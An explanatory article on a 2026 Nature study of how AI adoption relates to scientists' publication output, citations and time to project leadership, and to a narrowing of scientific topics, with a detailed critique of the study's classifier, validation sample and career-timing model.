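# The 2026 Nature study of AI, scientific careers and the narrowing of science

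## What is the study, and what did it report?

Scientists have used artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse their data since the 1980s. The early programs mostly used statistics to sort measurements into classes or pick out the few quantities that mattered in a large table. From about 2015 researchers turned to neural networks with many layers, which learn patterns from images and other raw data. The best-known result is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins and won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Since the end of 2022 scientists have also had generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which produces text, images or code.

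In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues set out to measure what happens to science when hundreds of thousands of papers use AI. Across 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025, they compared papers that use AI with papers that do not, and scientists who use it with scientists who do not. They found that scientists who use AI publish more, collect more citations and lead projects sooner, but that papers using AI collectively cover a narrower range of topics.

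The study has four authors. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li work in the Department of Electronic Engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Li also belongs to Zhongguancun Academy in the same city. James Evans is a sociologist who directs the Knowledge Lab at the University of Chicago and also has a post at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Xu, Li and Evans designed the research, and Hao, a doctoral student of Li's, analysed the data.

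Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) first posted the work in December 2024 as a preprint, a public draft that no journal has yet reviewed. It was originally titled *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* and was later retitled to match the *Nature* article. *Nature* received the manuscript on 2 January 2025 and accepted it on 14 November. Giovanni Colavizza, Luis Nunes Amaral, Catherine Shea and at least one anonymous reviewer reviewed it, and their reports are public.

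Evans declared a commercial affiliation with Google, where he leads a team that works on collective intelligence, according to Brown (2026) in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*. The article states that Google had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. It is hard to tell which way this interest might bias the study, since half of it is favourable to AI and half is critical. The Tsinghua authors have a different stake. *Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026) reports that their team has built an "AI scientist" called OmniScientist, which Li presents as part of the answer to the narrowing that the study describes.

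### The question

Li told Zou that the work began with a puzzle. Celebrated breakthroughs with AI were multiplying, while other researchers had documented a decline in disruptive discoveries, which lead later scientists to cite the new work instead of what came before. Evans had already published an article in *Science* in 2008 on electronic publishing and the narrowing of scholarship. The new study cites that article when raising the possibility that individual and collective benefits conflict.

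A tool can be good for each scientist who uses it and still limit what scientists explore as a group. Imagine a hundred chemists who can each work on either of two classes of molecule. The first class has a large public collection of measurements and the second has almost none, so an AI tool gives quick, publishable results on the first and is useless on the second. Each chemist who moves to the first class benefits, but if ninety of them move, they will all be chasing small improvements on the same molecules, and only ten will be left to study the others. Evans similarly told Brown that the strategy is fine for some scientists, but that if everybody adopts it, they end up competing over "smaller and smaller performance advantages".

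AI could also broaden what scientists study. A tool that saves a chemist six months on well-measured molecules might leave more time for neglected ones, or make previously unusable measurements useful. Some crowding is also healthy, and Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help scientists replicate results and reach solid solutions to core questions. The argument from incentives therefore shows only that a conflict is possible, and one has to look at what scientists published to see whether it occurred.

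### The papers

The data come from OpenAlex, a free database of research publications that grew out of a Microsoft project and is supported by non-profit organisations. In March 2025 it held 265.7 million papers. Hao and colleagues took the roughly 66.1 million English-language papers published in journals and conferences since 1980, dropped those with incomplete titles or abstracts, and kept six disciplines, which left 41,298,433 papers. The counts below are theirs, but the shares are a separate calculation from those counts.

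| Discipline | Papers | Share of the 41.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24,315,342 | 58.9% |
| Biology | 18,392,040 | 44.5% |
| Physics | 5,138,488 | 12.4% |
| Materials science | 4,755,717 | 11.5% |
| Chemistry | 4,209,771 | 10.2% |
| Geology | 2,380,666 | 5.8% |

The shares add up to 143% because one paper can belong to several disciplines. More than half of the papers are medical, so a pooled figure reflects medicine and biology far more than geology.

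The authors excluded computer science and mathematics because most papers that invent or improve AI methods appear in those two fields. The authors wanted to study how AI affects other sciences, separately from how AI itself develops. They also excluded the social sciences and humanities, as well as engineering, environmental science and geography. The article gives no specific reason for excluding the last three.

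Each paper's discipline depends on topic labels that OpenAlex assigns by algorithm, from the words of the title and abstract. Within the six disciplines, Hao and colleagues found 26,165 papers that had appeared in eight AI journals and conferences. They used these papers to train their classifier, and they describe no step that removes them from the later comparisons. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) warns that the algorithmic labels have "numerous issues" and need more scrutiny. It also lists the accuracy of OpenAlex's author records as an open question, which matters for any result about careers because following a career means knowing which papers belong to the same person.

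As a check, Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 23.6 million papers that also appear in Web of Science, a more selective commercial database, and got consistent results. This is good evidence that the findings do not depend on obscure journals. It is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because the check used a subset of the same papers.

The authors divide the period into three eras. The machine learning era runs from 1980 to 2014 and starts with the decade in which researchers published back-propagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks. The deep learning era runs from 2015 to 2022 and is marked by ResNet, a design that made it possible to train very deep networks. The generative AI era starts in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The authors assign papers to eras by date rather than by method, so a 2024 paper that uses a 1990s technique counts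 towards the generative AI era.

That last era covers only 27 months and about 4.8 million papers, because the data stop in March 2025, and the authors call their analysis of it preliminary. The study is mostly about older AI tools that classify, predict and recognise patterns, rather than chatbots.

### The results

Two definitions come first. An AI paper is a natural-science paper that the authors' classifier, a language model that works from the title and abstract, flagged as using AI methods. There are 310,957 of them, or 0.75% of the total. An AI-adopting scientist is a scientist with at least one AI paper. With those terms, Hao and colleagues reported:

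- AI-adopting scientists publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists.
- They receive 4.84 times as many citations a year.
- Those who go on to lead a research project do so 1.37 years sooner.
- AI papers cover 4.63% less topical ground than other papers.
- Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22% less than papers that cite the same non-AI paper.

The article's own wording for the first two is "3.02 times more" and "4.84 times more", which a strict reader could take to mean 4.02 and 5.84 times as many. The University of Chicago, in its announcement, has "times as many", and that is the sense here. (The announcement also has 4.85 for citations where the article has 4.84.)

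The last figure, a 22% drop, concerns citations among papers that cite the same earlier paper, and those papers could all come from one discipline. Zou described it as a drop in collaboration across disciplines, but it doesn't measure collaboration.

### Citations and embeddings

A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier one. Scientists cite work they build on, but also work they mention for background, compare with their own or think is wrong. A paper's citation count is therefore a rough measure of how much other scientists have used or noticed it. Hao and colleagues follow common usage in calling this impact.

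Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) reviewed the theory and evidence on whether citations measure research quality in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*. They argue that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but they found no evidence that citations reflect whether research is sound, original or valuable to society. Originality matters most here. If AI papers collect more citations, they may contain new ideas, or they may refine old ones in a crowded field, where there are more people to cite them.

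Citation counts have more mundane problems too. *basics of metrics*, Imperial College London's guide for researchers, gives the example of a paper that becomes highly cited because others dispute it, and warns that review articles usually attract more citations than original research. Reviews don't explain the advantage of AI papers, which remained when Hao and colleagues removed reviews, editorials and similar items, about 9% of the papers in their citation analysis.

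Citations show who noticed a paper, but measuring the breadth of a body of research requires a way to calculate how far apart two papers are in subject. The study used embeddings for this. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a text a position, much as latitude and longitude give a town a position on a map. The language model in this study, SPECTER 2.0, turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers.

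The model's developers trained it on a large body of scientific literature, and on the citations between papers, so that papers on similar subjects end up close together. Two papers on predicting heart failure should be neighbours, and a paper on asteroids near Jupiter's orbit should be a long way from both. The distance between papers *p* and *q* is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended from two coordinates to 768:

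d(*p*, *q*) = √[(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + … + (*p*₇₆₈ − *q*₇₆₈)²]

None of the 768 numbers can be interpreted by itself; no single one represents "chemistry", for example. The distances also have no natural unit. The 4.63% in the list above is a difference between such distances, so it does not mean that AI papers cover 4.63% fewer topics. Because the training used citations, the distance between two papers probably depends partly on who cites whom and partly on what the texts are about.

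### Association and effect

All five figures are associations. Scientists who use AI publish more than scientists who do not, for example, but they might have published just as much without it. Nobody can observe the same career both with and without AI, so the best way to measure its effect is an experiment that gives AI to some scientists at random and withholds it from others. Hao and colleagues had only records of what scientists had chosen to do.

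A laboratory with a generous budget, a large store of measurements and two good programmers would probably publish a lot whatever methods it used. It is also more likely than most to try AI. If the data include many such laboratories, scientists who adopt AI will publish more than the rest even if AI contributes nothing. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who enters them rather than by what they do.

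The finding about breadth has the same problem. If AI works only where there is plenty of data, AI papers will be concentrated in data-rich subjects and cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. This would be true even if no scientist had given up a subject to use AI, and in that case science as a whole would have lost nothing.

Hao and colleagues use both causal and correlational language. In the abstract, they write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics. In the results section, they write that AI research "is associated with" a smaller range, which is what the comparison supports. They also compared scientists with similar early careers, and they conclude from this that AI itself contributes to the career advantages. Yet near the end they write that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage between AI adoption and scientific impact".

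Summaries for the public have mostly dropped the caution. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* calls AI "a career accelerator" for the individual and "a narrowing force" for science. Brown wrote that researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many articles as "comparable peers", but the figure of 3.02 compares all AI-adopting scientists with all other scientists, not just comparable ones.

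## How did the researchers find AI use in 41 million papers?

No database records which papers used AI, and 41 million papers are too many for anyone to read. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, says people have been trying to work this out "for years, if not for decades" (Zhao, 2026, *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*).

Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify AI papers rather than search for phrases such as "machine learning" or "neural network". A phrase search depends on a list that somebody has to choose and that goes out of date, and a neuroscientist who writes about a neural network may mean one made of living cells. Nearly everything else in the study depends on the classifier, because it determines which papers count as AI papers and therefore which scientists count as AI-adopting.

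### Training the classifier

The classifier consists of two copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One copy processes titles and the other processes abstracts. Hao and colleagues added a final layer to each copy that turns its output into a probability that the paper uses AI, and averaged the two probabilities. Suppose a paper has the title "Survival after heart surgery in older patients" and an abstract that describes a neural network. The title might get a probability of 0.1 and the abstract 0.9, for an average of 0.5.

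Both copies have a length limit, 16 tokens for a title and 256 for an abstract. A token is a word or a piece of one, and technical words often break into several, so 256 tokens can be fewer than 200 words. Medical abstracts are often longer than that, and the model doesn't process text past the limit.

The researchers had to train BERT on examples of AI papers and other papers before it could tell them apart. Labelling hundreds of thousands of papers by hand would have taken too long, so they inferred the labels in two stages from where the papers were published.

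In the first stage, the positive examples were 26,165 papers from eight AI journals and conferences, such as the journal *Machine Learning* and the International Conference on Machine Learning. The negative examples were 291,035 papers, a random 1% of the remaining papers in the six disciplines. Because there were about eleven negatives for every positive, the researchers repeated positive examples until the two groups were balanced. They trained the model on 90% of the examples for 30 rounds, tested it on the other 10% after each round, and kept the best version.

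In the second stage, the researchers ran this model on every paper in the database and averaged the probabilities for each journal and conference. They chose as new AI venues those with an average above 80% and more than 100 papers, along with any that had "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in their names. This gave 31,311 positive examples and, with a fresh random sample, 231,258 negative ones. They trained for another 30 rounds and combined the best models from the two stages to classify all 41.3 million papers.

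The weakness of this approach is that it labels papers by venue rather than by content. A biologist who uses a neural network for one step of an analysis usually publishes in a biology journal. If the random sample included that paper, the classifier was trained to treat it as a negative example. The positive examples are mostly papers in which AI is the main subject, so the classifier is likely to be better at finding papers that resemble those at AI conferences than papers where AI is one tool among several. The second stage adds more venues but chooses most of them using the first model's classifications, so it can miss the same kinds of papers.

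Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024) used a different method to build DeepDiveAI, a dataset of AI-related literature. They also worked in two stages and ended with a BERT classifier. But after a rough first selection, they had a larger language model, Qwen2.5 Plus, label a random tenth of the selected papers one at a time, and trained BERT on those labels. This method allows an AI paper in an ordinary journal to serve as a positive example, but it also makes the larger model's mistakes part of the training data.

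The training papers apparently stayed in the data, so they also affect the final count. By a separate calculation, the 31,311 positive examples from the second stage equal about a tenth of all the AI papers in the study. Up to a tenth of the "AI papers" may therefore come from venues devoted to AI.

### What counts as AI

The classifier labels a paper as AI if it resembles the positive examples closely enough, without being given a definition of AI. The best way to see what the category contains is therefore to look at the methods in those papers. Hao and colleagues extracted method names from the abstracts of the AI papers and ranked them by frequency. The table shows the top three in each period, with neighbouring periods merged where the top three were the same.

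| Years | Most frequent | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | Expert systems | Artificial neural networks | Knowledge bases |
| 1991–2000 | Artificial neural networks | Principal component analysis | Expert systems |
| 2001–2005 | Artificial neural networks | Support vector machines | Principal component analysis |
| 2006–2015 | Support vector machines | Artificial neural networks | Principal component analysis |
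| 2016–2024 | Convolutional neural networks | Support vector machines | Random forests |
| 2025 | Convolutional neural networks | Support vector machines | Large language models |

These methods have little in common. An expert system applies rules written by human specialists. Principal component analysis, which statisticians have used since the early twentieth century, condenses many measurements into a few combinations that capture most of the variation. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates two classes of data. Random forests combine the predictions of many simple decision trees, and convolutional neural networks mostly analyse images. Large language models are the technology behind ChatGPT.

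The lists also include methods that many scientists would simply call statistics. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, comes first in chemistry for 1980 to 1990 and fourth in medicine for the 1990s.

Only some of the papers that use older methods such as logistic regression count as AI papers. Medical researchers use logistic regression routinely, and the study has 24 million medical papers, so the total would be far higher than 310,957 if every paper using it counted. Whether a paper counts presumably depends on how much the rest of its abstract reads like machine learning, but it's hard to say exactly where the cutoff is.

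The study's examples of correct classification show the same breadth. The 2021 article on AlphaFold counts as one AI paper, and so does a 2006 study of brain scans from healthy people at rest, because it used independent component analysis, a way of separating mixed signals.

Large language models are a recent addition. Across all six disciplines, they ranked sixth in 2023, fourth in 2024 and third in the first months of 2025. In materials science they were already second in 2024, but in physics they had reached only eighth place by 2025. Some of these papers probably study a language model instead of using one as a tool. For example, if a medical paper tested whether ChatGPT can pass a licensing exam, the classifier would label it an AI paper.

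### How common AI papers are

The overall share of 0.75% is an average over 45 years, and AI papers were much rarer at the start than at the end. In geology, their share of all papers grew 10.7 times between 1980 and 2025. (The first version of the preprint, which covered 67.9 million papers, had a larger count of AI papers.)

The share of scientists who use AI grew much faster. Hao and colleagues report 135-fold growth in geology, the lowest of the six disciplines, and 362-fold growth in physics, the highest. The faster growth may partly reflect how they count. They count every author of an AI paper as an AI-adopting scientist, and research teams have grown over the period, so a typical AI paper now adds more people to the count than it did in 1980.

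Multiples like these also depend heavily on a very small starting number. If the classifier wrongly flags a roughly constant share of papers, the errors would inflate the early figures proportionally more, because there were few real AI papers then. This would make the growth look smaller than it was.

Growth sped up from each era to the next. After ChatGPT's release, the monthly increases continued at about the same pace at first and accelerated later. The authors point out that scientists needed time to adopt the new tools and that peer review delays publication.

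### The check by experts

To test the classifier, Hao and colleagues had experts label 1,320 papers, 220 from each discipline. Each discipline's papers were in two groups of 110, and each group included papers from all three eras. Three experts labelled each paper independently, without seeing the classifier's result, and the majority decided the label.

The experts agreed with one another almost completely. The authors measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that one would expect by chance:

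κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means the experts always agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. The overall value was 0.964, and the value for each group of 110 papers was at least 0.939.

The classifier did less well against the experts' majority verdict. It had an F1-score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The F1-score combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really are AI papers, with recall, the share of real AI papers that the classifier flagged:

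F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The validation tables give only the classifier's F1 score, 0.875, and not its precision or recall. If those two were equal, one in eight flagged papers would be a false positive and the classifier would miss one in eight real AI papers. The same score could also come from perfect precision and a recall of 0.78, or the reverse. Scores varied by subject, from 0.826 in one of the geology groups to 0.935 in one of the medical groups. They were a little lower for papers from before 2015 (0.852) than for later ones (about 0.89).

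The high agreement among the twelve experts is less reassuring than it looks, because they had similar training. All of them have a background in electrical engineering and computer science. One also has a background in physics and another in biology, but none has a background in medicine, chemistry, geology or materials science. Eleven have doctorates and one was a doctoral student. People with this training can recognise machine learning methods, but they may also share a view of what AI includes. For example, engineers often learn principal component analysis in a machine learning course, while a chemist may regard it as ordinary statistics. A panel with more chemists might have agreed less.

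The authors also report that the classifier wrongly flagged a paper in a geoscience journal on representing and communicating "deep uncertainty" in climate change assessments, which involved no AI. The classifier gave a lot of weight to the words "deep" and "representing", which are common in papers on deep learning. A keyword search could have made the same mistake. Hao and colleagues consider such errors rare because the classifier's F1-score is high, and they expect little effect on their results.

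### What the published scores imply

The calculations under this heading are separate from the study and use only the numbers in its validation tables. They show that the sample cannot have been a simple random sample of the 41.3 million papers.

If 0.75% of papers use AI, a random sample of 1,320 should contain about ten AI papers, but the kappa values rule this out. When three people each answer yes or no, kappa depends only on *s*, the share of papers on which the vote was split, and *p*, the share of all votes that were "yes, this is AI".

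κ = 1 − *s* / [3*p*(1 − *p*)]

The second physics group has 14 papers from the generative AI era, with a kappa of 0.899. The experts must have split on exactly one of these papers. If they had split on none, kappa would be 1, and if they had split on two or more, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to exceed 0.25, which is impossible. So *s* is 1/14 and *p* is either 0.38 or 0.62, which means the experts counted either five or nine of the 14 as AI papers. The same method gives a share between about one third and two thirds in all nine groups with a kappa below 1 for this era.

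The F1-scores narrow this down further. The score for the same physics group is 0.875, which is possible with 14 papers only if the classifier flagged seven correctly and made two mistakes in total. There must then have been at least seven AI papers, which rules out five and leaves nine. The classifier found seven of them, missed two and flagged nothing wrongly.

Working through all twelve groups in this way, and checking the totals against the overall scores for the era, gives the following picture for the 190 papers from the generative AI era:

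| | Papers |
|---|---|
| AI papers, according to the experts | 110 or 111 |
| Papers that the classifier flagged | 93 or 94 |
| Correct flags | 91 |
| Wrong flags | 2 or 3 |
| AI papers that the classifier missed | 19 or 20 |

So about 58% of these papers were AI papers. The authors write that they sampled at random, but some step must have raised the share of AI papers. That is sensible, since ten AI papers would be too few to test a classifier on. But they do not describe the step, and the interpretation of the F1-score depends on it.

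In this era, precision was about 97% and recall about 82%, so the classifier rarely flagged a paper that did not use AI, and most of its errors were misses. If the flagged papers in the sample were a fair selection of all flagged papers, precision should be similarly high in the full set, which would mean that most papers in the study's AI group do use AI.

Recall does not carry over in the same way. It depends on how many AI papers are among the roughly 41 million that the classifier did not flag. If the classifier missed AI use in just 0.5% of them, that would be about 205,000 missed papers. Even if all 310,957 flags were right, the classifier would then have found only 60% of the AI papers. Detecting a problem of this size would require a fairly large random sample of the unflagged papers, since 600 of them would contain about three AI papers.

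The sample does include unflagged papers. Experts judged about a fifth of the 96 or 97 from the generative AI era to be AI papers. If these were typical of all unflagged papers from that era, the classifier would have missed around 900,000 AI papers in 27 months, about three times as many as it found in 45 years. That seems implausibly high, so the unflagged papers in the sample were probably also unusually close to AI. Either way, the F1-score of 0.875 describes only the sample and can't be used to work out the classifier's recall across all 41.3 million papers.

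In the generative AI era, the classifier disagreed with the majority of the experts on 22 of 190 papers (12%), while individual experts disagreed with the majority in 9 of 570 votes (1.6%). The comparison favors the experts somewhat, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, but this is not enough to explain the gap. For that era, the figures don't support Zhao's report in the press that the classifier was "about as accurate as a human reviewer".

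AI papers that the classifier missed would barely change the averages for the non-AI group, since even 205,000 papers are a tiny part of it. The more serious concern is that the papers the classifier finds may differ from those it misses. A paper that names its neural network in the title may attract different readers, and cover different topics, from one that uses a similar network to clean up its images and mentions this only in the methods section. The study's results apply most clearly to papers that prominently mention their use of AI.

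### What titles and abstracts leave out

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss AI use that authors don't mention in the title or abstract. This may be a moderate problem for the older methods, because scientists who train a model to get their main result usually say so in the abstract. It's a much bigger problem for generative AI. A chemist who uses ChatGPT to write analysis code, search for earlier work or improve a draft's English has little reason to mention it in the title or abstract. The study then classifies the paper as non-AI, and the chemist as a non-user if none of their other papers count as AI papers.

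In a 2025 article that Hao and colleagues cite, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues tried to measure one kind of hidden use. They looked for style words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and estimated from the excess that language models had helped write at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. This method cannot identify which papers had help. It detects only help with writing, and only when that help affected the choice of words, so the estimate is a minimum.

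That figure is 18 times the study's 0.75%, but the two measure different things. The higher figure covers help with writing in a single recent year, while the study's figure covers 45 years and AI as a visible part of the research. Together they suggest that many recent papers in the study's non-AI group had some help from a chatbot. Comparing AI and non-AI papers from 2024 therefore cannot isolate the effect of chatbots, because both groups include chatbot users.

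The share of papers identified as AI depends as much on which papers are searched as on the method used. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes classifiers that the Georgetown University centre ran on more than 260 million publications from six merged sources, including a preprint server and Papers With Code, a site for machine learning research. A share calculated from that collection would include much of the research that develops AI, which Hao and colleagues tried to leave out, so it would probably be well above 0.75% even if both classifiers worked perfectly.

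## How large are the career gains of scientists who use AI?

Scientists depend on grants and promotions, and the committees that award them look at what an applicant has published and how often others have cited it. Evans described this to Brown as a matter of "survival". Hao and colleagues used the classifier's sorting of papers to compare AI users with other scientists on such measures, and found that AI users do better, often by a wide margin. However, the two groups differ in many ways besides AI use, so the gaps don't measure how much AI helped.

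### Citations to AI papers

AI papers received 98.70% more citations a year than other papers. This comparison covers the 27.4 million papers, out of 41.3 million, that have intact reference records in OpenAlex. The gap appears in all three eras and lasts for decades after publication.

A few highly cited papers can raise an average like this, so Hao and colleagues also compared papers at the same rank within each group. At the threshold for the top 1%, AI papers had 152.39% more citations a year than other papers. At the threshold for the top 5%, they had 48.27% more. The share of papers with fewer than three citations a year was only 2.49% lower for AI papers. The typical AI paper therefore probably has a much smaller advantage than 98.70%, and a small number of highly cited papers account for much of the average.

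To test whether any fashionable technology would show the same pattern, the authors also repeated the comparison for nanotechnology, using papers with "nano" in the title. They found that citations to those papers eventually fell to the level of other papers, while AI papers kept their advantage.

One reason may be that AI research later grew so much. Only papers from before 1995 can have a thirty-year citation record, and the few AI papers from that time had a large new audience in the 2010s. The study's example is a 1988 paper on forecasting diabetes with a learning algorithm, which two papers from 2020 and 2021 cite as a foundation.

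The authors tried to separate core citations, which are to work that a paper builds on, from superficial ones. AI papers received 98.70% more core citations than other papers, the same figure to two decimal places as for all citations. This could be right if core citations make up the same share of the total for both kinds of paper, but it may also be a copying error.

AI papers also appear more often in leading journals. Journal Citation Reports, a commercial ranking, divides journals into four quarters. The share of AI papers was 18.60% higher in the top quarter than in all journals together, 1.59% higher in the second quarter, and lower in the bottom two. These differences are relative, so if 0.75% of all papers used AI, the share in the top quarter would be about 0.89%. The ranking also depends on citations to each journal, so these differences are not independent evidence of quality.

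The standard version of the disruption score sorts later papers into three groups: *a* papers cite the work but none of its references, *b* papers cite both, and *c* papers cite only the references.

D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

A score near 1 means that later scientists cite a paper instead of its predecessors, and a score near −1 means that they cite both. Across 23.2 million papers, AI papers had lower scores than other papers despite being cited more. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI papers mostly develop existing fields rather than start new ones.

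That may be right, but the score could also be low because of how papers cite methods. A biology paper that uses a neural network usually cites the well-known papers that introduced the method, and so do later papers that use the same method. Each of those later papers counts towards *b*, even if the biology in the first paper was completely new.

### Output and citations per scientist

The comparison covers 5.38 million scientists. Each year, those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as the others and received 4.84 times as many citations. (Zhao applies both figures to whole careers, but they are annual rates.) Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports that in physics, scientists who use AI receive 183 citations a year and those who don't receive 51. The ratio is about 3.6, well below the overall 4.84.

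Most of the citation gap comes from the number of papers. A scientist who publishes three times as many papers would get about three times as many citations even if each paper were cited no more often than anyone else's. Dividing the citation ratio (4.84) by the paper ratio (3.02) gives about 1.6 times as many citations per paper. This is a rough calculation from the published averages, not a result of the study.

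Many people in the data publish only briefly. A student who writes two papers and then takes a job in industry counts as much in the average as a professor, and is unlikely to have written an AI paper. Hao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for scientists who had published every year for at least five or ten years.

| Scientists | Number | Papers a year, AI-adopting relative to others | Citations a year, AI-adopting relative to others |
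|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,377,346 | 3.02 times | 4.84 times |
| At least five years without a break | 1,495,265 | 2.40 times | 3.88 times |
| At least ten years without a break | 525,716 | 2.41 times | 4.31 times |

The gap in output between scientists who use AI and those who don't shrinks when short careers are excluded, which suggests that short careers explain part of the headline figure. The gap is still large, and it doesn't shrink further when the minimum career length rises from five years to ten. But even among scientists with long careers, those who publish more have more chances to write the single AI paper needed to count as an adopter.

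### How the study traced careers

The project began when a colleague told Evans that AI was helping scientists get ahead, according to Riddle (2026), who interviewed him for NPR. Evans recalled hearing that scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to have their own laboratory. OpenAlex doesn't record who runs a laboratory, so Hao and colleagues inferred seniority from the order of names on papers.

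In much of natural science, the last author of a paper is the head of the group. The study treats the last author of every paper as the project leader. It classes scientists as junior until their first paper as last author, and as established from then on, even if they never lead another project.

This would not work if most papers listed their authors alphabetically. About 16.89% do, but short lists are often alphabetical by chance, and a list of two names is half the time. When the researchers shuffled the names at random, 15.31% of the lists came out alphabetical. They take the difference, 1.58%, as the share of papers that use alphabetical order on purpose.

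They also checked their definition against scientists' statements of what they contributed to a paper. Junior scientists mostly ran experiments and analysed data. The share of conceptual work, such as coming up with ideas and writing, rose during the junior years and levelled off at 60% or more once they became established. This is decent evidence that last authorship marks a real change of role, but becoming a last author is easier than becoming the head of a laboratory. A postdoctoral researcher who supervises one student's paper could be its last author years before getting a permanent job.

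The authors counted scientists as having left science if they published no papers after 2022. They call this a three-year threshold, but the data end in March 2025, so some of these people had gone only 27 months without publishing. Scientists often stop publishing for a while and come back. Of these gaps, 76.94% lasted three years or less, so nearly a quarter lasted longer. Results were similar with thresholds of two and four years. Errors in OpenAlex's author records could also create false exits, because one person split into two records can look like one scientist who left and another who arrived.

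The authors removed people whose papers all fell within one year, and people who were last author from the start. They also removed everyone who published after 2022, because they could not tell how those careers would end. That left 2,282,029 careers.

Everyone in the career analysis had stopped publishing by the end of 2022, including the scientists who became established. The sample therefore leaves out, for example, a scientist who took up deep learning in 2016, started leading projects in 2019 and is still working today. It also provides no evidence about generative AI, as the authors acknowledge.

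### Time to leadership

The figure of 1.37 years comes from a model of waiting times. Hao and colleagues started with a birth–death model, which biologists use for populations that gain and lose members. They defined "birth" as a scientist's first paper and "death" as the end of the junior stage. They fitted one model to the scientists who became established and another to those who left.

The model assumes that entries and exits occur at random but at steady rates. The time *t* that a scientist spends as a junior then follows an exponential distribution, and the share still waiting after *t* years is

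S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

A larger λ (lambda) means a shorter wait. Among scientists who eventually became established, the best fit was λ = 0.130 for those who did not use AI and 0.158 for those who did. By a separate calculation from these values, about 12% of the non-adopters still waiting would become established in any given year, compared with 15% of the adopters.

The average of an exponential distribution is 1/λ. The authors use the average for waits longer than one year:

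E[*t* | *t* > 1] = 1/λ + 1

The extra 1 follows from the steady rate. Someone who has already waited a year is no closer to promotion than a newcomer, so they can expect to wait another 1/λ years on top of the first. (The derivation printed in the article omits a division by e^(−λ), but its final formula is correct.) With the fitted values:

- without AI, 1/0.130 + 1 ≈ 8.70 years
- with AI, 1/0.158 + 1 ≈ 7.33 years

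The first sum actually comes to 8.69, because the published λ is rounded. The difference between the averages is 1.37 years.

A few very long waits raise both averages. In the same model, half of the non-adopters become established within about 6.3 years and half of the adopters within about 5.4, a difference of just under a year. These medians are also calculated from the published λ values.

The assumption of a steady rate is unrealistic, because a second-year doctoral student is much less likely to lead a project than someone who has been publishing for eight years. The curves still fit the data closely, with R² values of 0.987 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the close fit is weak evidence for a steady rate, because the share still waiting can only fall over time, and many smooth curves would fit such data well.

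The more serious problem is that the study excluded everyone who was still publishing. Someone who started in 2010 is in the sample only if they had stopped by the end of 2022, so their wait can't have been longer than 12 years, while someone who started in 1982 could have waited 40. AI papers were rare until recently, so scientists who adopted AI probably started later on average, and their group would be missing more of the long waits. This would make their average wait look shorter even if AI made no difference.

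The effect could be large. If waits followed the curve for non-adopters, with λ = 0.130, but nobody with a wait of more than 21 years could appear in the data, the average would fall from 8.70 years to about 7.1. That drop is larger than the whole 1.37-year gap between the groups. The real distortion is probably smaller, because the cutoff also removes long waits among non-adopters. But Hao and colleagues describe no adjustment for the year in which a career began, so it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain after one.

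The study's second piece of evidence is that established scientists on AI papers are 10.77% younger, counting from the start of their careers, than those on other papers. The authors compared papers from the same year, which should avoid most of the problem with start dates. However, younger scientists may be quicker to take up new methods, which would produce the same difference without anyone being promoted sooner.

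### The chance of becoming established

The waiting times describe only the scientists who became established, and many never do. Hao and colleagues report that 45% of junior scientists who used AI became established, a share 13.64% higher than among those who did not use it. This difference is relative, so the share among non-adopters must be about 39.6%, and the gap is about 5.4 percentage points.

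This result has much weaker statistical support than the others. The reported *P* value is below 0.2 in four of the six disciplines. A *P* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. The highest of the four values is about 0.17, and the values for the other two disciplines were evidently 0.2 or higher.

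The higher chance of promotion for AI-adopting scientists is plausible but not well established for each discipline, possibly in part because of how the authors tested it. They compared 46 yearly values for each group instead of the two million individual careers. Few scientists used AI in the 1980s, so the early values probably fluctuate a lot, yet each counts as much as a recent one. A test on individuals might have given a clearer answer.

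Neither percentage is a forecast for scientists starting out now, because the sample excludes all established scientists who are still publishing, as well as junior scientists who are still waiting to become established.

### Smaller teams

AI papers have fewer authors. Across 33.5 million papers, Hao and colleagues found these averages:

| Team members | Non-AI papers | AI papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
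| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31.14% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −10.77% |

AI teams have 1.33 fewer people on average than other teams, and junior members account for about two thirds of the difference. (The 10.77% in the table also appears in the article as the figure for the age of established scientists, so one of the two may be an error.) The article uses the word "decreased" for the number of junior scientists, but this is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a decline over time. Research teams in general have been growing.

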